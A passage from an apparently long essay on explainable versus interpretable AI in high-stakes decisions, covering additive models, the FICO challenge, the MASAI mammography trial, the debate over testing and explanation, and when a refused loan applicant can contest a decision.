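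Very short models have limits. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on 1,000 of the Florida cases in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Their own five-input logistic regression was right 68 percent of the time, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. Since 48 percent of these people were rearrested, always predicting "no" would have been right 52 percent of the time. In two other datasets, adding ten inputs, including employment and substance use, helped their model rank people by risk. In one of these datasets, the half of the people rated riskiest by the larger model included 80 percent of those who later returned to prison, compared with 74 percent for an established tool. A logistic regression with 15 inputs is still fairly easy to read, so this result counts more against two-input models than against interpretable models in general.

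### Additive models and the asthma rule

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a starting value, each f is a curve fitted to the data, and g converts a probability into a total that can be any number. In logistic regression, every curve is a straight line. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, like the extra penalty in the previous section for applicants who had both a low income and a missed payment. To explain a prediction, the reader looks up the person's value on each curve. Each number is the amount the model adds to the total, so unlike a SHAP value, it doesn't depend on a reference customer chosen afterwards.

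*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known example. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a separate program that learned readable rules found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent these patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

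The researchers could have corrected the neural network's treatment of asthma in several ways, but they chose logistic regression because they did not know what other dangerous patterns the network had learned.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted additive models with 46 inputs to data on 14,199 patients from the same project. They also predicted which patients of a large hospital would return within 30 days of discharge. The table shows each model's AUC. For pneumonia, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

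| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single inputs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive models learned the asthma pattern too, but an expert could see the curve and delete or redraw it. The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had missed both patterns, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained them as well.

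Someone with only a black box could have changed the asthma input and seen the predicted risk fall, but they would first have had to suspect a problem with how the model treated asthma. A readable model can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Its reader still has to know medicine, because nothing in the data shows that the asthma pattern is dangerous.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO gave researchers a dataset and asked them to predict who would default on a loan. Entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it, according to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*. A Duke University team that included Rudin submitted an additive model instead. Rudin reports that it won a prize from FICO, and that interpretable models performed as well on this dataset as black boxes with added explanations. A later paper by the team,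 *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), gives the model's AUC as around 0.80.

The data suited this approach. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's original entry, points out that each of the 23 inputs was already meaningful on its own, and that most methods perform almost equally well on such data. The challenge therefore did not test whether an interpretable model could compete on raw data such as millions of bank transactions.

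### Many good models

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. Many different models may fit a finite dataset almost equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin suspects that large, varied sets are common, because very different methods often reach similar accuracy on the same data.

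The Florida rule lists are a small example of this variety. In seven of the ten training rounds, CORELS typically produced three rules, and in the other three it added a fourth, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would get a "yes" from the longer list and a "no" from the shorter one. Rudin welcomes this variety because it lets experts choose the model that makes most sense to them, but the 24-year-old might see the disagreement as grounds to contest the prediction.

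The argument makes a simple model likely but does not prove that one exists for a particular task. Rudin nevertheless calls DARPA's assumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She adds that interpretability can improve accuracy in practice. When she helped predict failures in New York City's power grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models let the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

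### Images, secrets and long models

The trade-off is harder to dismiss for images, sound and language, where the inputs are pixels or words with little meaning of their own. Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in image recognition, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into the network. She describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head and throat, with parts of training photographs and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. Users can see which parts it matched, but they may not know why it rates two parts as similar, because it also learns its own measure of similarity.

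Trade secrecy is a commercial obstacle, and the only one that Rudin thinks needs a change in policy. A company that charges for each prediction cannot easily sell a model made of three rules that customers could copy. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. Some fear that people will game a published score, but she replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement. Debt ratios fail this test because a higher credit limit lowers them even when the borrower's debt stays the same. Publication would expose the flaw, but the lender would bear the losses until it had a better measure.

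Interpretable models can also take more work to build. Experts have to decide what would be readable in their field, and finding the best short model is a hard computing problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train. Rudin considers this extra work small compared with the consequences of a flawed high-stakes decision.

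A more basic problem is that an additive model can grow too large to read. The hospital-return model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts cannot carefully examine so many, and suggest sorting the terms by how much each affects a particular patient's score. Often fewer than 100 matter for that patient. The terms explain the patient's score exactly, but another rule like the asthma one could remain unnoticed among the thousands of others.

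Rudin makes a similar suggestion for loans. A lender could refuse anyone who meets any condition on a long list, such as having four bad past accounts, and tell each applicant just one condition they met. That would be a true and sufficient reason for the refusal. But an applicant who met two conditions and fixed only the one they knew about would be refused again.

Even a model with few terms can be hard to read if its curves are irregular. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the terms for pairs of inputs in popular additive models fluctuate too much for users to check them meaningfully against what they know. Koike proposes restricting each of these terms to a simple bell-like shape. On six benchmarks, the restricted model was about as accurate as standard additive models without pair terms and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted ones. Users may therefore have to give up a little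 accuracy to get a model they can check.

### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

Many recent comparisons use the explainable boosting machine, an additive model from Microsoft Research that *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as comparable in accuracy to leading black boxes. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested it on cardiovascular survey data, where it scored 0.8430. Two kinds of boosted trees scored 0.8430 and 0.8439, a neural network 0.8432, and TabICL, a large model pretrained for tables, 0.8440. The study had set 0.005 in advance as the threshold below which differences were negligible, and by this standard the additive model was no worse than any competitor. It also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes.

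Results on other tabular datasets are more mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that beat established interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. It matched boosted trees on some datasets and did slightly worse on at least one. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that on tabular data, additive models compete with neural networks, particularly when the datasets are small, but boosted trees generally outperform neural networks. Deep networks usually do best where data is plentiful.

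For tabular data with meaningful inputs, which includes most credit and criminal records, the best additive models now often score within a few thousandths of the best black boxes. A lender that claims to need a black box for such data should have to show how much better it performs. This makes Rudin's weaker duty easy to justify. The stricter duty would also need a definition of "the same level of performance", such as a margin of 0.005 fixed in advance. Lawmakers would still have to decide how many terms a model can have before it no longer counts as interpretable.

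### Readable reasoning around a language model

Rudin's duty has little effect where no interpretable alternative exists. Public bodies have begun to use large language models (LLMs), and Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that "[o]ne cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". Leonelli proposes using the LLM to read and write, but leaving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which others and probabilities show how strongly.

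For a benefit claim, the process would work as follows:

1. Experts and legal authorities design the network, with variables such as income, employment, residency and contribution record.
2. The language model reads the claimant's documents and proposes a value for each variable.
3. The network checks whether these values are consistent, and sends the language model back to the documents if they are not.
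4. Once the values fit together, the network calculates the probability that the person is eligible.
5. A language model puts the result into words, and the authority keeps a record of each step for appeals.

A claimant could then challenge a particular value, or a dependency the experts had built into the network. But a black box would still extract the values from the documents. If the language model misread a monthly income of 1,200 euros as 2,100, and nothing else in the file contradicted it, the network would calculate correctly from a false figure. The claimant could catch the error only by seeing the extracted values.

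The design is still conceptual. Leonelli calls the translation between language and the network's variables the most uncertain part. Researchers would also have to work out how to turn a language model's answers into usable probabilities, and when the system should stop prompting the model to look again.

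## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation

In Leonelli's design for benefit claims, a language model whose workings nobody can follow still extracts the figures from a claimant's documents. The practical way to find out how often it misreads an income is to test it on documents that people have already checked. A fourth group of writers would apply the same reasoning to the whole decision. They argue that organisations should use tests like those for new medicines to show that a system works, and that explaining how it works matters less and can do harm.

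### Aspirin, lithium and neural networks

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research group in Toronto developed some of the main methods for training neural networks, said in 2018 that regulators should judge these systems by how they perform. A neural network learns from examples, so its developers cannot tell a regulator exactly how it reaches its answers. Hinton argued that people cannot explain most of what they do either.

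The philosopher Alex John London made a fuller case in 2019, using medicine. He argued that doctors know too little about causes to meet the standard that critics of black boxes expect of them, which is to justify their decisions from well-understood causes, as a structural engineer can justify the design of a bridge. Doctors have had better evidence that aspirin and lithium help than of why they do. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

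Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials showed that this was false. London concluded that where causes are poorly understood, preferring a readable model to a more accurate one leads to more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. People can also mistake a correlation in a readable model for a cause. One hospital model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of readmission, but doctors can't learn from that association how to prevent readmission.

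London drew a different lesson from the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. The model correctly predicted who would die under ordinary care, but it would have been a mistake to use it to predict who would die without intensive care. London argued that regulators should therefore limit each system to the task on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. This is sound advice, but someone has to notice that the two tasks differ, and in the pneumonia project a readable rule alerted the researchers.

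### The charge of a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics hold machines to a standard that no human official meets. A judge who explains a sentence does not reveal the mental process that gave one factor more weight than another. People are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. Ordinary explanations refer to beliefs and aims. We can explain that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she had overspent and was saving for a house, and nobody expects us to describe her neurons as well. Yet the House of Lords committee was prepared to delay the use of neural networks until their decisions could be fully explained.

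Zerilli and colleagues are less hostile to explanation than Hinton. They support a legal right to one, and object only to the demand that it describe a system's inner workings. They would accept feature attributions and counterfactuals, such as telling a driver that driving less at night would have lowered their insurance rate. They would set the standard according to the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Parole decisions would need regular independent reviews of performance, while a certificate might be enough for software that recommends films.

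People do seem to apply two standards. In three experiments reported by Bonezzi (2022), people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022), summarising the research for the British Psychological Society, says this may be because people wrongly believe that they understand how other humans decide. This would explain the double standard but would not show whether it is justified.

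In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that a stricter standard for machines is fair even if humans are equally opaque. Human opacity is familiar and much the same from person to person. AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly, so they may fail in ways nobody has seen before, including better-hidden forms of discrimination. Hill would be just as cautious about a strange new kind of human, and so denies that this is a double standard.

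Unfamiliar failures are a reason for both more testing and more transparency, so Hill's argument does not favor either one. But engineers can repair some failures only by examining how the system works internally. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max flown by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. Its flight-control software relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. The software could truthfully be described as acting on a false belief about the plane's angle, but an engineer needs to know that it had only one source for that belief. Engineers can also redesign software far more easily than anyone can change a brain, which is another reason to expect more openness from those who build it.

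### Medical writers who distrust current explanations

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021, based on the weaknesses of existing methods. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports their argument that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but not check a single case. If a method highlights the kidney in a scan, the doctor cannot tell whether the software responded to the kidney or to something else in the same area, and has to rely on intuition. Ghassemi also worries that people find explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

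Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021) that post-hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the black box works. After a mistake, an investigator may have to piece together approximate explanations of several black boxes in one device. Requiring every device to be explainable would also exclude some of the most accurate models for images and genetic data.

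Rudin makes much the same criticism of post-hoc explanations, but would replace the black box with a readable model. Babic and colleagues would usually keep the black box and test it, and they compare it to a prescription drug. Many doctors know little about a drug's trials but have good reason to trust it, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it and other experts have examined it. AI devices did not yet deserve the same trust, because the FDA had cleared most of them as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, usually without a clinical trial.

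Some in medicine think imperfect explanations are still useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve a doctor's working understanding of a system and help the doctor justify a decision based on it.

### What this camp would require

Supporters of testing would replace a duty to explain with several duties to produce evidence:

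- Local validation: the organisation tests the system on records from the people it will serve, because accuracy in one place may not carry over to another.
- Randomised trials: for higher-risk uses, researchers assign people by chance to the new system or to existing practice, and compare outcomes that matter to them. The intended users operate the system, since a doctor may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.
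- Error rates for subgroups: the organisation reports mistakes separately for groups such as women, older people and ethnic minorities.
- Monitoring after release: the organisation keeps measuring accuracy as the population, the software and working practices change.

A system can be accurate overall and still fail often for a subgroup. Suppose it is right for 97 percent of a majority of 900 people and 77 percent of a minority of 100. It is then right in 873 + 77 = 950 cases, or 95 percent overall, but its error rate is 3 percent for the majority and 23 percent for the minority.

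In the 2010s, these duties would have forced Wisconsin to validate COMPAS on its own offenders and Houston to audit its teacher ratings.

### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, is the best example of what testing can achieve. It assigned 105,915 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. The software was Transpara version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

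*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how Transpara, a neural network, sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, where the trial's lead researcher works.

The researchers first checked that the new method was safe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. The difference was not statistically significant, so the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined. Later analyses covered everyone in the trial. The detection rates below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, and the other figures come from epocrates, a medical reference service.

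| Measure | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancer detection was 29 percent higher, a statistically significant difference. With about 53,000 women in each group, this amounts to roughly 74 additional cancers detected. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, which is the kind of subgroup result that people who value tested performance over explanation ask for.

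The hardest test was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. ecancer reports 12 percent fewer with AI support. The trial was designed to test whether the new method was no worse than the old one by more than a set margin, and the 12 percent difference was not statistically significant, as an expert panel notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The difference may therefore be due to chance. Higher sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than a fall in interval cancers, because it also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm. The panel thinks such cancers are unlikely to account for the result, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

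The trial did not require anyone to explain why the network gave a particular scan a high score. The software's marks showed radiologists where to look but not why, and the comparison would have been equally valid if the software had used another method. But at least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial tested radiologists and software working together, and its results cannot justify letting the software decide alone.

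A hospital that works differently also cannot assume that the MASAI result would apply to it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In one, AI replaced one of two radiologists and detection was about the same. In the other, a Korean programme in which one radiologist reads each scan, detection rose by 13.8 percent with AI support. The review calculates an average for all three but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. Evidence from routine use has to fill some of these gaps, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* provides such evidence from Germany.

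### What a good average leaves out

An error rate describes a group, so it cannot show a person whether the decision about them was correct. In the interim results, 22 of every 1,000 women screened with AI support were called back, and about six of those 22 had cancer. A woman who is called back does not need to know why the software flagged her scan, because further examinations will show whether she has cancer. A refused loan applicant has no such second test. If the lender has wrongly recorded a late payment, a model that is highly accurate on average can still be wrong about this applicant. To find the error, the applicant needs to know which data affected the decision. The lender will not find it by monitoring results, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

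Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations of single cases are more useful for records like these than for images. A doctor knows what a glucose level means and can judge whether it should matter for this patient, whereas a pixel means nothing by itself. A doctor may also distrust a prediction after learning that the software treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless.

Testing can also miss a flaw that the training and test data share. The program that sorted posts about religion by words such as "Posting" passed its test because the test posts had the same pattern. The problem is more serious with police records. If officers arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, a model can learn that bias and predict arrests accurately, and a test against later arrests will score its biased predictions as correct.

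A randomised trial is less vulnerable to this problem because it records what happens when people act on the predictions. It would probably have exposed the asthma pattern, but only after some patients had gone home without the care they needed. Cinà and colleagues therefore recommend both testing every medical system thoroughly and using explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. They add that trials are slow and expensive, and often enrol people who differ from the patients doctors see.

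Many social decisions have no agreed right answer to test against. No examination can settle whether a teacher is good or a six-year sentence is deserved, the way a biopsy can settle whether a woman has cancer. *To explain or not to explain?* lists the lack of an agreed truth among the arguments against explanation in medicine, because it makes a sufficiently detailed explanation hard to give. It is a greater problem for testing, since nobody can measure accuracy without a correct answer. Babic and colleagues concede part of this. When software predicts kidney damage to decide who gets scarce dialysis machines, they want a readable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Testing the prediction cannot settle who should come first, which is a question of justice.

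Human decision-makers can also be questioned and held to their reasons. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this protects people as much as it seems to. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of a witness, and stated reasons may hide the real ones. People are also easily satisfied by a reason. In a 1978 experiment, they were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if they were given one, even one as empty as having to make copies.

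These findings show that reasons are poor evidence of how a person reached a decision. Reasons are still useful because they commit the person who gives them. If an official refuses a benefit because a form is missing, the claimant can produce the form, and the next claimant can demand the same treatment. Neither claimant could use an accuracy figure to hold the official to anything.

### Where testing is enough

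The argument for relying on tested performance is strongest when everyone agrees on what counts as the right answer, that answer later becomes known, and the person affected wants the same thing as the organisation. Much medical diagnosis meets these conditions, including reading mammograms and detecting irregular heart rhythms. Even in these cases, human involvement matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

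The argument fails for sentencing, dismissals and the rationing of treatment, where the right answer depends partly on rules and values. Tests are still necessary, because an inaccurate forecast leads to a worse sentence than an accurate one. But they cannot show whether the forecast should affect the decision, or by how much.

Lending falls between the two. Repayment is a clear outcome, so a regulator can require a lender to prove that its model predicts repayment well and makes no more mistakes about one group than another. But a model can pass that test and still refuse some people who would have repaid. Those applicants bear the consequences of mistakes that only the lender has agreed to accept.

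## The view that people are owed a justification and a way to contest

Some lawyers and philosophers think institutions should defend their decisions with reasons, and change a decision when those reasons are inadequate. Suppose a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it. The applicant wants to know whether the refusal was right, and who will reverse it if it was wrong. The lender cannot resolve this complaint by citing an accuracy figure, and these writers think that describing its formula is not enough either.

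### Transparency without power

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned that a right to an explanation could fail in the same way as online consent. Few people read the privacy policies that websites ask them to accept, and their click mainly gives the company permission to collect data. They feared a similar "transparency fallacy" for automated decisions. A person harmed by a decision would have to discover that software was involved, request an explanation, understand it and act on it. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to do this.

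An individual right is also poorly suited to addressing harms to groups. Each refused applicant sees only their own refusal, but discrimination may be visible only across thousands of refusals, and Britain and many EU countries had no general system of class actions. Edwards and Veale added that simplified explanations leave out unusual cases, and that people in unusual circumstances may be the most likely to ask for an explanation. They knew of no research on whether this was so.

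Edwards and Veale drew on *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), in which Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford disputed the assumption that seeing into a system gives people control over it. As Edwards and Veale summarise the argument, someone may work to find and interpret the information and then learn that they can change nothing. Attention to the software can also distract from the institution that uses it.

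Earlier cases partly support this view. Eric Loomis could check his COMPAS answers, but his sentence still stood. The Houston teachers ended the dismissals without seeing the formula. Australian welfare claimants did benefit from learning the method, but only after campaigners publicised it.

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warned again of "an illusion of remedy". By then they thought that providing meaningful information about a system's logic was more feasible than people commonly assumed, and that this made the danger greater. The paper still gives individual rights a firm place alongside other remedies.

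### Inscrutable models and nonintuitive ones

Someone can fully understand a model and still be unable to judge it. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) call a model inscrutable if its rules are too complex, numerous and interdependent for people to follow, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot tell why the patterns behind them exist. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. If a lender added 0.3 points to its loan formula for applicants who had done the same, the formula would still be easy to read, but nobody could tell whether the 0.3 reflected carefulness, wealth, age or chance.

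Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations address inscrutability, then rely on people's intuition to judge whether the model's reasoning makes sense. Intuition worked for the pneumonia model because doctors know that asthma is dangerous. Selbst and Barocas point out that if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, even an expert would not have known how to judge it.

People can also too easily make up a plausible story to explain a model's behavior. The developers of LIME found that an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which seems natural because wolves live in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and they concluded that the story would have been just as convincing if it had been the huskies.

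They therefore look for reasons outside the model, in records of which options the developers considered and rejected, and what constraints they worked under. The lender would have to document why its formula deducts an extra 0.6 points for a missed payment when the applicant's income is below 35,000 euros, and whether it had tried a formula without that penalty. Such records can show that the developers took care, though careful developers can still build a bad model.

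Selbst and Barocas also object to making counterfactuals the main remedy. They argue that telling an applicant how to qualify next time takes the lender's rules as given, which shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the designers to the applicant.

### Reasons that a borrower can use

Górski applies a similar criticism to credit. A bank that sends a customer the model's weights, or the output of a tool meant for developers, may technically comply with a transparency rule while telling the customer nothing usable. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". In Górski's earlier research, lawyers were unsure what to do with the passages that such tools had marked as important.

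His alternative comes from the courts, where judges have to give reasons. A judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a score from an outside agency should meet the same standard. The bank should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, then explain how they justify the refusal in a way that both the customer and the supervisory authorities can follow.

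In a technical explanation, the bank might tell the applicant with an income of 30,000 euros that their missed payment took 1.5 points off the score. To justify the decision, the bank would also have to identify the payment, cite the lending rule that makes it relevant, and defend the heavier penalty for people on low incomes. If the bank's only defence is that the training procedure produced this penalty, the applicant can contest the penalty on that ground.

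Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules because the models can present false information as fact. But as Miller observed, a justification need not describe how the decision was made. Someone would have to compare the bank's letter with what the system did, so a justification still needs a faithful explanation to be checked against.

### What makes a decision wrong

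Górski wants customers to have arguments for a challenge but does not define when a challenge should succeed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to define this in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They treat recourse and contestability as counterparts. Recourse assumes the refusal was correct, while a challenge starts from the claim that the applicant would have repaid all along. Researchers have studied recourse in detail but have neglected contestability, partly because it lacked clear definitions. Lenders also have little reason to hand out evidence against themselves.

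The definitions are based on the lender's own aims. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with the data x repays, and let τ be the lender's threshold. The data warrant approval if p(x) > τ. The lender knows neither y nor p(x), so it approves if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file. The estimate, the data on file, or both may be wrong.

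| Term | Meaning | Example with a threshold of 85 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The decision misjudges the true outcome | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemically contestable | The decision misjudges what the true data warrant | The lender refuses someone whose true data give a 90 percent chance of repayment |
| Somewhere contestable | The lender would decide wrongly about some similar person | The refusal is right, but someone with a slightly higher income would wrongly get a loan |
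| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is wrong for some similar person | The model gives that person 70 percent instead of 75, and a refusal is right either way |

An applicant refused a loan despite an 80 percent chance of repayment may well have repaid it. The refusal would then be wrong given the true outcome but not given the data, because a lender that sets a threshold accepts some mistakes of this kind. People can also argue that the threshold is too strict, or that the lender's aims are unjust. Freiesleben and colleagues leave those disputes aside and ask when a lender should, by its own standards, reverse a decision.

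An error about a similar person is not enough to support an applicant's complaint. Most models make some mistakes, so such an error is weak evidence that the model was wrong about the applicant.

### Why common explanations reach only nearby errors

People usually judge an explanation by a rule of thumb, such as that similar people should get similar decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when the rule is correct, a conflict between it and a standard explanation shows only that there is an error somewhere near the case being explained.

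They show this with an invented model. Suppose that a person's true chance of repaying is x, and that the lender should approve people whose x is at least 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so the lender approves people whose x is between 0.25 and 0.75. People count as similar if their values differ by less than 0.1.

- Counterfactuals can conflict with the rule that similar people should get the same decision. A person at 0.2 gets a refusal and learns that 0.26 would have been enough. There is a mistake, but it is the approval at 0.26, where the true chance is only 26 percent. The refusal at 0.2 was correct.
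- LIME can conflict with the rule that a better value should not lower the estimate. For a person at 0.6, LIME finds the line 2 − 2x, which slopes downwards. The estimates nearby are indeed wrong, since someone at 0.55 gets 90 percent instead of 55. But the lender rightly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, so LIME has not revealed a single wrong decision.
- Anchors, a later method by LIME's developers, finds conditions under which the decision almost never changes for similar cases. It can conflict with a rule about what should be sufficient for a decision. For a person at 0.55, it reports that any value between 0.25 and 0.75 leads to approval, although values below 0.5 should lead to refusal. The approval of someone at 0.49 is wrong, while the approval at 0.55 is right.

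If the rule of thumb is wrong, it does not even follow that a similar case was decided wrongly. For example, a lender may treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only the 18-year-old has the legal capacity to borrow.

The paper also gives an example from German credit data. A model rejected a request for 1,344 marks but would have accepted a request for 1,382 from the same person. This result is absurd, but it does not show whether the applicant would have repaid. The model was a decision tree that the researchers had allowed to overfit. It was right in 68 percent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70 percent. An applicant who discovered this could reasonably ask the lender to withdraw the model, even without proof that their own refusal was wrong.

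### Evidence that should overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal: incorrect data, predictive multiplicity and overruling evidence.

Incorrect data is the simplest ground for contesting a decision. If the missed payment belonged to another person with the same name, the applicant's correct score is 0.4 instead of −1.1, and the lender should approve the loan. The lender could defend the refusal only by disputing its own formula. Other errors do not change the decision. If the missed payment was real but the file listed the applicant's income as 30,000 euros instead of 32,000, the corrected score is −0.94 and the refusal stands. Applicants therefore need to see all the data about them, including what the lender collected elsewhere, and to try out corrected values on the model.

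Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models disagree about the same person, like the Florida rule lists that disagreed about a 24-year-old. Suppose that the lender's training procedure, run on the same data with a different random starting point, could just as easily have produced this equally accurate formula:

score = −2 + 0.09 × income − 0.6 × missed

The applicant now scores −2 + 2.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 and gets the loan. Nothing about the applicant or the evidence has changed, so the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice. Freiesleben and colleagues require that the models have similar accuracy and come from the same selection process, so that they fit the developers' background knowledge equally well.

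The disagreement has a simple measure:

θ = the smaller of (share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

If the lender draws 100 such models at random and 30 approve the applicant, θ is 0.3. If the right answer is yes, 70 models are wrong, and if it is no, 30 are wrong. A randomly chosen model therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of misjudging this person. For the two loan formulas, θ is 0.5, its highest possible value, though two models are far too few for a reliable estimate. The lender should draw the models without looking at the applicant's data, so that nobody can search for a model that gives the answer they want.

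This measure shows how much the decision depends on the choice of model. It does not give the probability that a particular refusal is wrong, because the 70 models that refuse may be the correct ones. Strong disagreement among the models is a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker reason than a data error for reversing the decision automatically.

Overruling evidence consists of facts that the model does not consider. If software flags a student for cheating, the student could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The loan applicant might show that a bank's computer failure caused the missed payment. The refusal may have been right given the applicant's income and payment history but wrong given everything now known. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs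 on all the evidence they have. They offer a proof that, with the best possible predictions, extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

This holds for the number of mistakes when the threshold is 50 percent, but it can fail when the threshold is stricter. Suppose 90 percent of a group would repay and the lender requires 85. The lender approves everyone and is wrong about 10 percent. New information then splits the group into halves with repayment rates of 96 and 84 percent. The lender refuses the second half and is now wrong about 44 percent of the whole group. A threshold of 85 percent makes sense only if the lender considers a bad loan almost six times as costly as a wrongful refusal. By that measure the extra information still helps the lender, but many reliable borrowers lose their loans. The principle is therefore a better argument for hearing an applicant's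 new evidence than for letting lenders collect more data about everyone.

Overruling evidence is also hard to handle because the lender has no formula for weighing, for example, a letter about a computer failure. The applicant has to persuade someone that the letter matters. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend allowing such evidence especially when the model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the person. Evidence could not help an applicant who will repay only because they later win the lottery.

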